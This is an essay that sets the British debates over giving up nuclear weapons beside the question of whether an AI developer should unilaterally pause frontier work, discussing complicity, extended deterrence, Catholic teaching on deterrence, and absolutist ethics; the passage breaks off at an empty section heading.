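In 1981 the economist Robert Neild published a short book against the British bomb. The political theorist John Dunn, reviewing it in the London Review of Books (*How to make up your mind about the Bomb*), called the case for an independent deterrent "derisory" and saw nothing but gain in giving it up, but predicted that doing so would "hardly stir much interest in any other country". These two judgements form what can be called the small-difference dilemma. If an arsenal adds little safety, a country loses little by giving it up, but for the same reason it achieves little.

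The dilemma does not defeat the case for disarming, but it means that smaller considerations, such as money and accidents, decide the matter when the effect on safety is close to zero either way. McMahan accepted this. He treated any influence on other countries as a bonus, and held that disarmament had to be compatible with the security of Britain and the West without that influence. But the benefits and risks of disarming need not both be small, so an arsenal that adds little may be well worth giving up, or one that usually adds little may be well worth keeping.

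Dismantling an arsenal may set an example even if the arsenal was worth little. Zuckerman denied that the superpowers would notice British disarmament, but he hoped they would learn from Britain how few weapons were enough. McMahan replied that they had ignored that lesson for more than twenty years. Unilateralists had a similar problem, because a country that gives up weapons it calls useless makes no obvious sacrifice. Disarmament would impress only governments that valued the British force more than the unilateralists did.

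Whether a small arsenal makes a difference can also depend on a threshold. Zuckerman guessed that the power to destroy ten cities was enough to deter. While the American arsenal backs Britain, the alliance is far past that threshold even without the British submarines. Without American backing, the submarines could determine whether Britain has a deterrent at all.

Some harms of a small arsenal do not shrink when other countries have more weapons. Britain pays for its submarines, and the people of Glasgow live near them, whether the superpowers have 500 warheads or 50,000.

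Even a tiny share of a large harm counts, as the philosopher Jonathan Glover argued in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager. Nobody can feel the effect of any one bandit, but a hundred people still go hungry. Glover treated separately the question of whether people may do harm because somebody else would do the same if they didn't. AI developers rely on that excuse more than nuclear states did.

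### Replacement, acceleration and influence

Three different claims about one developer's effect are easy to confuse:

- **Replacement:** if the developer left, others would do the same work anyway.
- **Acceleration:** its presence makes the others go faster.
- **Influence:** its presence changes how its rivals behave, for example how carefully they test their models.

Replacement was hardly an issue for Britain, because no other country would have taken over its submarines. When an AI company closes, its competitors can hire its engineers, take on its customers and buy its chips. Measuring replacement would mean tracking those resources and checking whether rivals reached the same capabilities by the same date. No leading developer has closed, so this evidence doesn't exist. In the nearest case, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude by summer 2022 and held it back, partly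 to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began. Replacement was quick in that case, but Anthropic withheld only a product and continued its research.

A participant in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* used the replacement argument against Anthropic, claiming that it makes no difference which company leads. If a clever enough AI can work out how to make AI safe, any leading company will use it for that, since none wants to lose control. If the problem is too hard for such an AI, whichever company leads will fail. This argument leaves out the case Anthropic is counting on, in which a careful developer can solve the problem but a careless one can't.

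Evidence that Anthropic speeds up the field would include rivals moving up launch dates or cutting safety tests short because of it. Critics have mostly offered informed opinion. One contributor to *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* thinks the company puts a little pressure on competitors to release products less carefully, and that its founding sped up the field more than its presence does now. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) found that companies were relaxing their safeguards as they competed, but this finding does not isolate Anthropic's share of the pressure.

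Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote most of that code, and Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure cannot show how much slower rivals would be without Anthropic, because they have their own coding models.

The evidence for influence is more specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. It also says that some companies installed similar filters against biological weapons, and that the policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Dubach (2026) objects in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could have produced the same frameworks. The British government did ask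 leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

Separating the two causes would require testimony from inside the rival companies, or a case in which Anthropic acted when no government was applying pressure. The events of September 2026 come close to such a case. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. That is hard to explain without Anthropic's influence, although a promise is easy to make.

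If Anthropic can influence its rivals' standards, it can lower them as well as raise them. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use its abandoned promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic of lobbying against strong regulation. Anyone who credits the company with the frameworks of 2023 should also count any such harms against it.

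*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a critic's piece, summarizes the company's strategy as staying at the frontier to keep "a seat at the table". Churchill made the same argument for a British bomb. Like Zuckerman, Anthropic claims that others follow its example but doubts that they would stop if it did. The two beliefs are consistent, because developers give up much less by copying a safety framework than by copying a pause. But this means that an example has the least influence when following it requires the most sacrifice.

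The post that opened the discussion of a pause argued that one developer could make a difference. It proposed that Anthropic stop work on capabilities for three months, let outsiders verify this, and ask other developers to join. Altman and Hassabis had both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". When Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute. A sceptic replied that the company could make such a move only once and that it was very unlikely to lead to a global pause. The German reaction supports the claim that governments notice restraint, but calling for an institute falls far short of halting development.

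### Leaders and followers

How much difference one AI developer makes depends on its position in the race. Suppose company A leads B by four months and C by twelve.

- If A leaves, the frontier stands still for up to four months, until B reaches it. A's staff and chips may help B get there sooner.
- If B leaves, the frontier does not stop, but A's lead over its nearest rival grows from four months to twelve. A could then spend eight more months on safety without being overtaken.
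- If C leaves, neither the frontier nor A's lead changes.

A developer in close second place may create more time for caution by leaving than the leader would, but only if the leader is willing to use that time. The leader's exit delays progress at the frontier whether or not anyone else is careful. A distant follower changes little by leaving unless it sets an example, and it would struggle to do that, since people will suspect it left because it was losing.

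Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested in June 2026 that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That holds only until another laboratory builds a better model, which access to the best existing one would make easier. The new leader would then have to accept the same rule, so the halt lasts only if every likely leader agrees to it. Howard was arguing that Anthropic, which he considered the top laboratory, was doing the opposite of what its stated fears required. He did not want a slowdown himself.

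Britain would have saved money by disarming, but an AI developer that closes gives up nearly all its income. The leading developer would lose the most, so its exit would be the most convincing warning. A developer that is behind can limit its loss by joining forces with the leader instead of closing. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised something like this, saying that if a safety-conscious project came close to building highly autonomous AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would first have to decide that the rival was both ahead and careful enough.

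## Giving up nuclear weapons while relying on an ally's

The claim that Britain's submarines added little to its safety rested largely on the protection of the American arsenal, known as extended deterrence. This protection made disarming much less risky for Britain than for either superpower, but it also created a moral problem that a superpower would not have had. If a country gives up the bomb because it is wrong to threaten mass killing, and then relies on an ally to make the same threat, it seems to keep the benefit and leave the guilt to the ally.

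In a letter reproduced in Hansard (1981), the record of Parliament, the British defence secretary John Nott saw "no integrity" in demanding that Britain abandon its nuclear weapons as fundamentally immoral while it remained content to shelter under the American nuclear umbrella. He was criticising the British Council of Churches, though the charge soon applied better to others.

### The Church and the Bomb

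A working party of the Church of England (1982) concluded in *The Church and the Bomb* that just-war principles forbid the use of nuclear weapons. It recommended that Britain renounce its own deterrent and then phase out its other forms of reliance on nuclear weapons, eventually including the American air and submarine bases, while staying in NATO. The government replied that this would undermine deterrence and give the Soviet Union less reason to negotiate (Hansard, 1982).

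The church's General Synod debated the report in February 1983. Hugh Montefiore, the bishop of Birmingham, objected that the plan would let Britain shelter under the American nuclear umbrella while disclaiming moral responsibility for it. In *The Golden Calf*, an account of the debate, Wilson (1983) also saw "something morally questionable" in accepting the protection of allies who have the weapons while refusing to have any. The archbishop of Canterbury, Robert Runcie, feared a "traumatic effect" on NATO, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Church of England rejects unilateral A-disarmament* (1983). The Synod rejected the plan by 338 votes to 100.

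Whether the charge was fair depends on why the working party wanted Britain to disarm. *Reasoning about the Bomb*, Ruston's sympathetic review, sets out the working party's moral argument that it is immoral to threaten what it would be immoral to do. That argument applies to an American threat as much as to a British one. But the working party's case for giving up the British weapons in particular was mostly practical. It thought this would ease the pressure on other countries to build the bomb and simplify arms talks a little by removing one independent force. Neither of these reasons implies that the United States should disarm at once.

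In *Theology and Nuclear Weapons*, the working party's chairman, John Austin Baker, the bishop of Salisbury, called coercion a necessary evil that states should keep to a minimum (Baker, 1983). He wanted the Western alliance to cut its arsenal to a "minimum but sufficient deterrent" without waiting for Moscow. Someone who holds this view can leave the deterrent in American hands without hypocrisy. But Baker still has to explain why he tolerates a threat that his own report called immoral, and he gives the same answer as the American Catholic bishops, that it is a necessary evil.

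### Accepting or refusing the umbrella

Neil Kinnock, who succeeded Michael Foot as Labour leader in 1983, had to say whether a non-nuclear Britain would accept American nuclear protection. On the eve of the party's 1986 conference, he said on television that it would be "immoral" to keep relying on NATO's nuclear umbrella, according to The Spectator (1986). Denis Healey, his shadow foreign secretary, maintained that Kinnock accepted a role for American nuclear weapons. That same week, Healey told the BBC it was "not inconceivable" that some of those weapons would stay in Britain under Labour, but withdrew the remark within hours, according to Anderson's *Right On, Denis* (1986).

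Kinnock's answer on television was consistent but politically damaging. American officials warned that Labour's policy could lead the United States to withdraw from Europe, and nearly a third of voters gave the policy as their main reason for not supporting the party, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Non-Nuclear Policy Won’t Hurt NATO, British Laborites Assert*. Labour then softened its position on the bases, promising to remove them only after "complex and thorough discussion" with Britain's allies, according to the newspaper's later article *British Labor Party Leader, Back Here, Is Less Menacing*.

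New Zealand did give up its ally's nuclear protection. David Lange's Labour government, elected in 1984, barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports. In early 1985 it refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. Lange said his country did not want to be defended by nuclear weapons. In August 1986 the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, and in 1987 New Zealand wrote the ban into law. New Zealand could do without this protection because no nuclear power was threatening it and Australia, its nearest large neighbour, was still its ally. West Germany, with Soviet divisions just across its border, would have risked far more by doing the same.

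Since the late 1960s Japan has promised not to make nuclear weapons, own them or let them into the country, while relying on American ones for its defence. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, a campaigner's newsletter, reports a debate over relaxing the last of these promises in case the United States deploys a new nuclear cruise missile in East Asia. NATO's non-nuclear members also rely on their allies' nuclear weapons, but they take part in nuclear arrangements to very different degrees. Germany hosts American bombs and trains its own pilots to drop them, whereas Norway refuses to host any in peacetime.

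| Case | Own nuclear weapons | American nuclear weapons on its territory | American nuclear guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Church and the Bomb* | Give up | Remove in phases | Stay in NATO |
| Labour under Kinnock | Give up | Remove, later only after talks with allies | Leaders disagreed |
| New Zealand from 1986 | None | None, including on visiting ships | Lost |
| Japan | None | Policy forbids them | Kept |
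| Norway | None | None in peacetime | Kept |
| Germany | None | Yes | Kept |

### What the prohibition treaty asks of allies

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, turns part of this moral question into law. It forbids its parties to own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone in any way to do so. They also may not let another state station nuclear weapons on their territory. A party therefore could not host American bombs or train pilots to drop them. It would also struggle to justify signing a NATO statement that calls American nuclear forces the supreme guarantee of the alliance's security.

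The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does not forbid alliances with nuclear states. The Philippines has a mutual defence treaty with the United States and ratified the prohibition treaty in 2021, and Kazakhstan is a party although it belongs to a military alliance with Russia. An ally that joins the treaty must stop supporting the nuclear part of its protection, but it can stay in the alliance.

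It is unclear how little counts as assistance or encouragement. The Church of England's *The Ethics of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) described the treaty as an admirable diplomatic achievement but noted that states negotiated it in a little over six weeks, without the nuclear powers, and left important terms undefined. Australia would be a hard case. It has no nuclear weapons on its soil, but the satellite ground station it shares with the United States at Pine Gap helps to detect missile launches and might help to direct a nuclear war.

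The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The parties adopted it by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). Consensus was easier to reach because the states that depend most openly on nuclear weapons were not parties. The nuclear powers, Japan and the members of NATO have all stayed out. Australia has not joined either, though Kawasaki notes that the deputy speaker of its lower house attended as an observer.

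### Hypocrisy, complicity and free-riding

Critics of countries that give up nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's tend to conflate three complaints, though a country can be guilty of any one without the others. It may be hypocritical because it condemns a threat that it wants its ally to keep making. It may be complicit because it helps the ally make that threat. Or it may be a free-rider because it enjoys the protection and leaves others to pay for it.

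Whether the charge of hypocrisy holds depends on the country's reasons for disarming. In its 2018 paper, the Church of England distinguished Christians who think it always wrong to possess nuclear weapons from those who think it always wrong to use them but tolerable to keep them as a deterrent. Only a country that takes the stricter view contradicts itself by wanting its ally to stay armed. In his letter, Nott himself set aside arguments about cost and the spread of nuclear weapons as practical matters rather than ethical principles, so his charge does not apply to a country that disarms for those reasons. But he was wrong to put them outside ethics. If having fewer nuclear countries would make nuclear war less likely, that is a moral reason for a country not to have the bomb.

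This reason is much stronger for all the protected countries together than for Britain alone. The United States extends its promise to 29 non-nuclear members of NATO and to Japan, South Korea and Australia. If all 32 built their own weapons, the number of nuclear states would rise from 9 to 41, and the number of pairs that might misread each other would rise from 36 to 820. Most of those pairs are friendly, so the danger of war would grow far less than the number of pairs, but more arsenals would also increase the chances of accident and theft. A protected state can therefore consistently believe that one American arsenal is a lesser evil than 33 separate ones.

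A country's complicity depends on what it does, not on what it says. McMahan's view of what voters authorise implies that Japanese and German citizens authorise less than Americans do, because they do not elect the American president. But when their governments ask Washington to reaffirm its promise, they are asking another country to form the intention for them. Ruston, arguing against deterrence by bluff, condemned people willing to "hide behind the evil intentions of others". He thought the working party's plan entirely sensible, and did not consider whether his remark might apply to a disarmed Britain in NATO.

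The best defence is that a state can be protected without asking for it. The United States would keep its missiles for its own reasons, and a country that refuses bases, takes no part in nuclear planning and asks for no nuclear promise does nothing to maintain the threat. If burglars avoid a street because one resident is violent, the neighbours are safer, but they have not threatened anyone. This defence works for New Zealand but not for Germany. It would have worked for Britain only once the last American nuclear base had closed and Britain had stopped endorsing NATO's nuclear strategy.

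The charge of free-riding is about fairness, and it would be just as strong if the Americans defended their allies with tanks. An ally can answer it by contributing in other ways. The Church of England paper put the expected running costs of Britain's next nuclear force at about 6 per cent of the defence budget, which a disarmed Britain could spend on ships and soldiers. Washington also wanted most of its allies to stay non-nuclear and promised to defend them partly to persuade them, so allies that do without nuclear weapons are keeping their side of a bargain. A country that never asked for protection can cite the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that people do not owe a share of the cost of a scheme merely because it benefits them.

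The answers to the charges of complicity and free-riding can conflict. An ally that hosts nuclear bombs or buys aircraft to carry them is less of a free-rider but more complicit.

### Relying on someone else's AI

A company that stops training frontier models may still want to use them. Suppose it makes software that protects hospital networks and buys access to a rival's best model to find weaknesses before attackers do. It pays what the rival charges, so it is not free-riding. If it stopped because it thought there were too many frontier developers, it can buy from one of the remaining ones without hypocrisy. If it said that nobody should build such systems, it contradicts itself by relying on each new one, though continuing to use a model that already exists is easier to defend.

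Complicity is the complaint that still applies, and it can be more serious for a company that stops developing AI but buys a rival's than it was for a country under the nuclear umbrella. New Zealand paid nothing towards American missiles, but a customer's fees help to pay for the rival's next training run. To use invented figures, suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, so that the chance of at least one doing so is about 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, the total risk falls to about 7.8 per cent. But if its fees help a rival to move faster, and the rival's own risk doubles to 4 per cent, the total returns to about 9.6 per cent.

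Few customers are large enough to have that effect alone, and a company can reduce its contribution. It could use older models, or ones that anyone can download for free, and buy only from developers that allow outside evaluation. Defending hospitals is also among the best reasons to accept some complicity, because a refusal would harm patients.

A country might likewise forbid frontier training at home while counting on an ally's lead to protect it from a hostile state. This is consistent with wanting to keep the number of developers small, but not with believing that any such development is an unacceptable danger to everyone. Complicity again depends on what else the country does. A Dutch ban on frontier training, for example, would matter much less than a decision about whom the Dutch company ASML may supply, because the makers of the most advanced chips depend on its machines.

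The ally might also call such a country a free-rider, since the ally pays for the lead and the country shares the protection. The country could contribute electricity or chips, but these would help the ally build faster. Paying for safety research and independent testing would answer the complaint with less risk. The country can in turn raise Lackey's objection that the ally is exposing the country's people to a danger they have not accepted.

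An ally's promise of AI protection may be easier to believe than a nuclear one. An American president might have to risk American cities to keep a nuclear promise, whereas lending a model to repair a protected country's networks would usually carry no such risk. But the ally could cut off access within hours, and a country that had stopped its own developers might have no equally good model to use instead.

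Even a perfectly reliable ally offers only partial protection. Its AI may deter or stop an attack, but cannot protect anyone if the ally loses control of it. American nuclear weapons could also harm the countries they protect, for instance by causing a nuclear winter, but only if someone fired them. Suppose an ally's AI project lowers the chance that a hostile state will dominate both countries from 30 to 10 per cent, but carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that ruins everyone. A country that has stopped its own developers still gets the full 20-point reduction and still faces the full 10 per cent risk. If it stopped them because it feared a loss of control, it needs its ally to slow down too, but it can hardly press for that while it relies on the ally to stay ahead.

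## Moral integrity and refusing to take part

The critics of Kinnock and of *The Church and the Bomb* thought that anyone who calls a nuclear threat immoral should be ready to lose its protection. A few philosophers, most of them Catholics, agreed and were ready to lose it. They were absolutists, who hold that a person may never do certain things, whatever other people do and however bad the consequences of refusing. Their case for unilateral disarmament did not depend on Lackey's death ratio or on guesses about Soviet intentions.

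### Acts ruled out in advance

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made the argument before there was a disarmament movement. When Oxford University offered Harry Truman an honorary degree in 1956, she opposed it because he had ordered the atomic bombing of two Japanese cities. Her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She granted that the bombs had probably prevented a very bloody invasion. But she thought the Allies had faced that choice only because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and that a government could not excuse a massacre by pointing to a dilemma it had helped create.

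Anscombe was not a pacifist. She thought soldiers may kill attackers, and may sometimes cause civilian deaths that they foresee but do not intend. In "War and Murder" (1961) she blamed pacifism for some of the slaughter in war because, she argued, people who learn that all killing is wicked, and then decide they have to fight anyway, see no reason to spare anybody.

Her essay appeared in a book by British Catholics on nuclear weapons. Its editor, Walter Stein, drew the policy conclusion that the West had to give up its deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own. He argued that prudence can guide a choice only among means that are not already wicked, and that a deterrent needs people who are ready to commit murder.

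John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez wrote the fullest version, *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). Its main argument has four steps:

1. Nobody may intend to kill innocent people, even conditionally.
2. Western deterrence includes a threat to destroy cities, either in exchange for a lost city or as a final act of retaliation.
3. The threat is not a bluff, because it is a public policy that thousands of people must be ready to carry out.
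4. The Western nuclear states must therefore renounce it now, without waiting for an agreement.

Step 1 is the Wrongful Intentions Principle in absolute form. The book is unusual in how much it concedes about the consequences of disarming. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought that Soviet power was a real danger, that the West had a duty to resist it, and that no other defence could replace nuclear deterrence. They accepted that unilateral disarmament might well end in defeat, but still held that it was morally required.

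They also thought that Lackey and Kavka were both attempting a comparison that cannot be made, because no common scale exists for weighing life under tyranny against the deaths of millions. This seems too strong, since people can often tell that one disaster is worse than another without a unit to measure them in. But the four steps do not depend on this claim, because they rule out the threat before anyone compares results.

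Kenny shared their view of murder, but he also cared about consequences and reached a milder conclusion. He would have kept some missile submarines at sea without ever using them. Step 3 is a problem for this compromise, because crews who would fire when ordered still have the intention that Kenny condemned, and crews who would not fire are only bluffing.

### Church teaching from 1963 to 2026

The Catholic Church took more than fifty years to reach the absolutists' judgement on nuclear weapons, and it has been less clear about unilateral disarmament. In 1963 Pope John XXIII wrote that true peace depends on mutual trust and cannot rest on an equal supply of arms. Two years later the Second Vatican Council condemned the destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and man, but made no specific judgement on deterrence.

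John Paul II (1982) said in his *Message to the General Assembly of the United Nations* that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament, though not as an end in itself. He wanted reductions to be balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled, which is close to the opposite of unilateralism.

The American bishops adopted *The Challenge of Peace* (USCCB, 1983) in May 1983 by 238 votes to 9 (United States Catholic Conference, 1983). The letter condemned retaliation against enemy cities, even after an attack on one's own, and rejected any deliberate first use of nuclear weapons. The bishops ruled out any intention to kill the innocent, but could still accept deterrence because American officials had assured them that the country did not target Soviet civilians as such. They could see that this assurance was limited, since they had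 also learned that American plans listed 60 "military" targets inside Moscow. Finnis and his colleagues considered American deterrence policy a threat to kill civilians and thought the bishops should have condemned it.

Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* recounts that in 1979 the bishops would tolerate nuclear weapons as a lesser evil only while negotiations moved towards abolishing them. If that hope disappeared, they said, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession outright. The terms of 1983 accepted deterrence only as an interim policy that served solely to prevent others from using nuclear weapons and was accompanied by clear steps towards disarmament. In 1998 a group of 75 U.S. Catholic bishops reviewed those terms, concluded that the United States had come to treat deterrence as permanent, and condemned it.

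The popes also moved toward condemning the possession of nuclear weapons. In 2006 Benedict XVI called relying on them for security "baneful" and "completely fallacious" (quoted in America Magazine). In 2017 Francis said that people should firmly condemn their very possession, partly because of the risk of accidental detonation, and in Hiroshima in 2019 he called possession immoral. Leo XIV's *Peace be with you all* (2025) traced deterrence to "the irrationality of relations between nations", built on fear and domination by force. In July 2026 he wrote that disarmament and "not atomic weapons" brings peace (The Catholic Herald, *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book*), and in late November he was still appealing for an end to the arms race (ICN, *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race*).

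If possession is immoral, each state seems to have a duty to disarm whatever the others do. The popes have not insisted on this duty. Leo's message recommends diplomacy, mediation and treaties, as John Paul's did.

The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) reports that when Leo presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026, he said AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this with the Church's work against nuclear weapons. He meant that people should free AI from uses that serve domination, exclusion and death. The encyclical notes the good that AI can do in medicine and calls on people to build together for the common good, even if this takes longer. A company could follow this teaching without giving up frontier research, so it asks for much less than Francis's teaching on nuclear weapons.

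### George the chemist

Absolutists have to explain why it matters who does a wrong that will happen anyway. They appeal to integrity, which in this debate means not committing the wrong oneself. It differs from avoiding complicity, which means not contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. An officer who fires a missile at a city commits a massacre, while the electrician who wired his silo is complicit in it.

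The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would advance the research much faster.

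A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, since his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams thought something had gone wrong if this answer looked obvious. Under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. He would then have to drop his deepest convictions whenever another man's plans made it useful, and he would further research he abhors because someone else is eager to do it.

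The example shows that "someone worse would do it" is not enough to settle what a person should do. But it doesn't show that George must refuse, and Williams did not claim that it did. Nor does it support an absolute ban. In a companion example, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. If he refuses, their captor will kill all twenty. Williams supposed that Jim probably should shoot. George's refusal also doesn't reduce the danger from the weapons, because Williams stipulated that it speeds up the research. If the keener chemist were likely to cause a million deaths that George could prevent, many people who sympathise with George would want him to take the job.

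Williams used "integrity" to mean living by the commitments that make you who you are. George's wife sees nothing especially wrong with the research, so the example gives her no reason to turn down the same job. An AI researcher whose deepest commitment is to making the technology safe could cite Williams to defend staying at a frontier company. Anscombe's rule against murder applies to people whatever they care about, and an absolutist cannot derive such a rule from George's case.

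### Clean hands and other people's lives

Critics of refusals like George's call them morally self-indulgent, meaning that he cares more about his own purity than about the people the weapons will kill. Williams replied in 1976 that self-indulgence is a fault of motive. George is self-indulgent if he turns the job down so that he can think of himself as morally pure, but if he turns it down because of what nerve gas does to people, he isn't thinking about himself. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had already given a neater reply in "War and Massacre" (1972). He argued that nobody can rightly sacrifice his moral integrity for a good cause, because if the cause made the act right, he would keep his integrity in doing it. This argument answers the charge of selfishness, but it does not help anyone find out whether the act is right.

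The objection is harder for political leaders to answer. A private person who refuses to kill may lose her own life, but a president who disarms alone risks the lives and liberty of millions of people, many of whom reject his principles. The German sociologist Max Weber argued in 1919 that a politician has to answer for the foreseeable results of what he does, and cannot leave them to God. Absolutists reply that acting for others does not permit means that would otherwise be wrong. A guardian may spend everything she has on a sick child, but she may not have another child killed for organs. This reply is sound if threatening a city is like killing the other child. Kavka would say the two differ, because a threat that works kills no one.

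In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defended the immunity of civilians but allowed one exception, which he called supreme emergency. A government may attack civilians if it faces an imminent danger of an unusual, horrifying kind and has no other way to resist it. He thought Britain was in this position for a time after the fall of France, when its bombers were the only weapon that could reach Germany and a Nazi victory looked close. By the middle of 1942, with the Soviet Union and the United States in the war, Britain was no longer in that position, and most of the bombing of German cities came after that. Walzer held that even in a true emergency, the leaders who order such attacks do wrong and are guilty of it.

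He then said that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent, so states could keep threatening each other's cities while they looked for another way to stay safe. This stretches the exception a long way, because an emergency that lasts for decades is hardly imminent, and no Soviet attack was imminent in 1977. Moscow could also use the same argument to justify threatening American cities. The Australian philosopher Tony Coady has asked why only states should have this excuse, when other groups can face destruction too.

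Anthropic's old promise to pause had an emergency exception much like Walzer's. The company first widened the exception and then dropped the promise, which is what absolutists expect to happen once a rule has exceptions. The comparison with 1940 is also weak, because British bombers could hurt Germany, while a careful company that builds a dangerous model does nothing to a reckless rival unless its model can stop the rival's.

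### Whether building dangerous AI is wrong in itself

Alexander says one belief that would justify SURA is that racing to superintelligence is "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever its consequences. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* expresses a similar thought. Mowshowitz says he is no deontologist, but that building something that might kill everyone does seem rather evil in that sense. But he thinks SURA might be right even if this belief and the other three Alexander names were all false. He also says a builder needs a very good reason, which implies that there could be one, and Anscombe would not have said that about murder.

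Her own rule does not obviously apply to AI developers, who do not intend anyone's death. But she allowed that a person can murder without intending to kill, for example by burning down a house without caring whether anyone is inside. This is probably the best way to extend the prohibition to AI. A developer would reply that it does care and spends heavily on safety. That makes it better than the arsonist, but someone who checked most of the rooms before lighting the fire would still bear serious blame. Much then depends on how likely AI is to kill people and whether developers have a good enough reason to take that risk, a question an absolutist about murder does not have to ask.

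Vitalik Buterin instead starts from a principle he learned from Alexander's essays of the 2010s, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. The principle echoes the Golden Rule and Kant. One of those essays distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. Buterin thinks a race for a lead is symmetric. If every company that trusts itself more than its rivals speeds up, the ones that are wrong about themselves will speed up too.

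The test is less decisive than it looks because its result depends on how the policy is worded. It would be disastrous if everyone followed "Race if you believe you are the most careful", but excellent if everyone followed "Offer a mutual pause, and carry on only if others refuse", since there would then be a pause. Alexander can fairly say that the second is his policy. Buterin's rule describes what a good company would do among other good companies, but the dispute is about what it should do when one of the others won't cooperate.

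Alexander said as much in the reply that Pace quotes, saying he had never suggested that people should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender" if bargaining fails. He also applied his comparison with Ukraine to individuals and companies, and would not ask good people to desert Ukraine's army or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it.

An absolutist who is not a pacifist can agree with Alexander about Ukraine. Anscombe would have let its soldiers fight and its factories arm them, but she would have told the same soldiers to refuse an order to massacre a village, even if refusing lost them the war. So the analogy helps Alexander only if training a dangerous model is like fighting to defend a country. If it is more like the massacre, calling a refusal "surrender" just describes a consequence that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez had already agreed to accept.

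### How much risk a ban could forbid

Every act carries some tiny chance of killing somebody, so a ban on building what might kill everyone must specify how much risk is too much. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical work, later denied that anyone had thought in terms of such odds. If Buck's account is true, Compton set such a limit and would have refused absolutely to build the bomb only if the risk exceeded it.

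The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that under any fixed limit on risk, acts that are each allowed can add up to a risk that is forbidden. Suppose the ban starts at 1 per cent. A company could train two models, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each would be allowed. Together they would carry a forbidden risk of about 1.2 per cent, and ten such models would carry nearly 6 per cent. Counting a company's whole programme as one act would fix this, but the same problem would arise between companies. Five companies whose programmes each carried a 0.9 per cent risk would all comply, and together they would impose a risk of about 4.4 per cent. An absolutist rule applies to each person or company separately, so it has no natural way to forbid a total risk that none of them produces alone.

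Ordinary safety standards support much of the case for refusing to take part, without any absolute rule. British guidance of 2001 treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may normally impose on a member of the public. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance that it happens. In the survey that Alexander cited, more than half the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10 per cent or more. Spread evenly over a century, 10 per cent is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the British limit. A company responsible for a tenth of that risk would be at the limit, and the guidance is much stricter about accidents with many victims.

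These figures depend on opinions about AI as a whole, and regulators also weigh benefits. Still, the figures suggest that people can find it outrageous to build such systems without being absolutists, since they may only be asking AI companies to meet the standard applied to chemical plants.

A fixed limit can also make sense for someone who thinks risks should be weighed case by case. A company that weighs the risks of its own models has an incentive to conclude that the next one is safe enough. A numerical limit set in advance and checked by outsiders is harder for the company to rationalize exceeding.

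### The company and the employee

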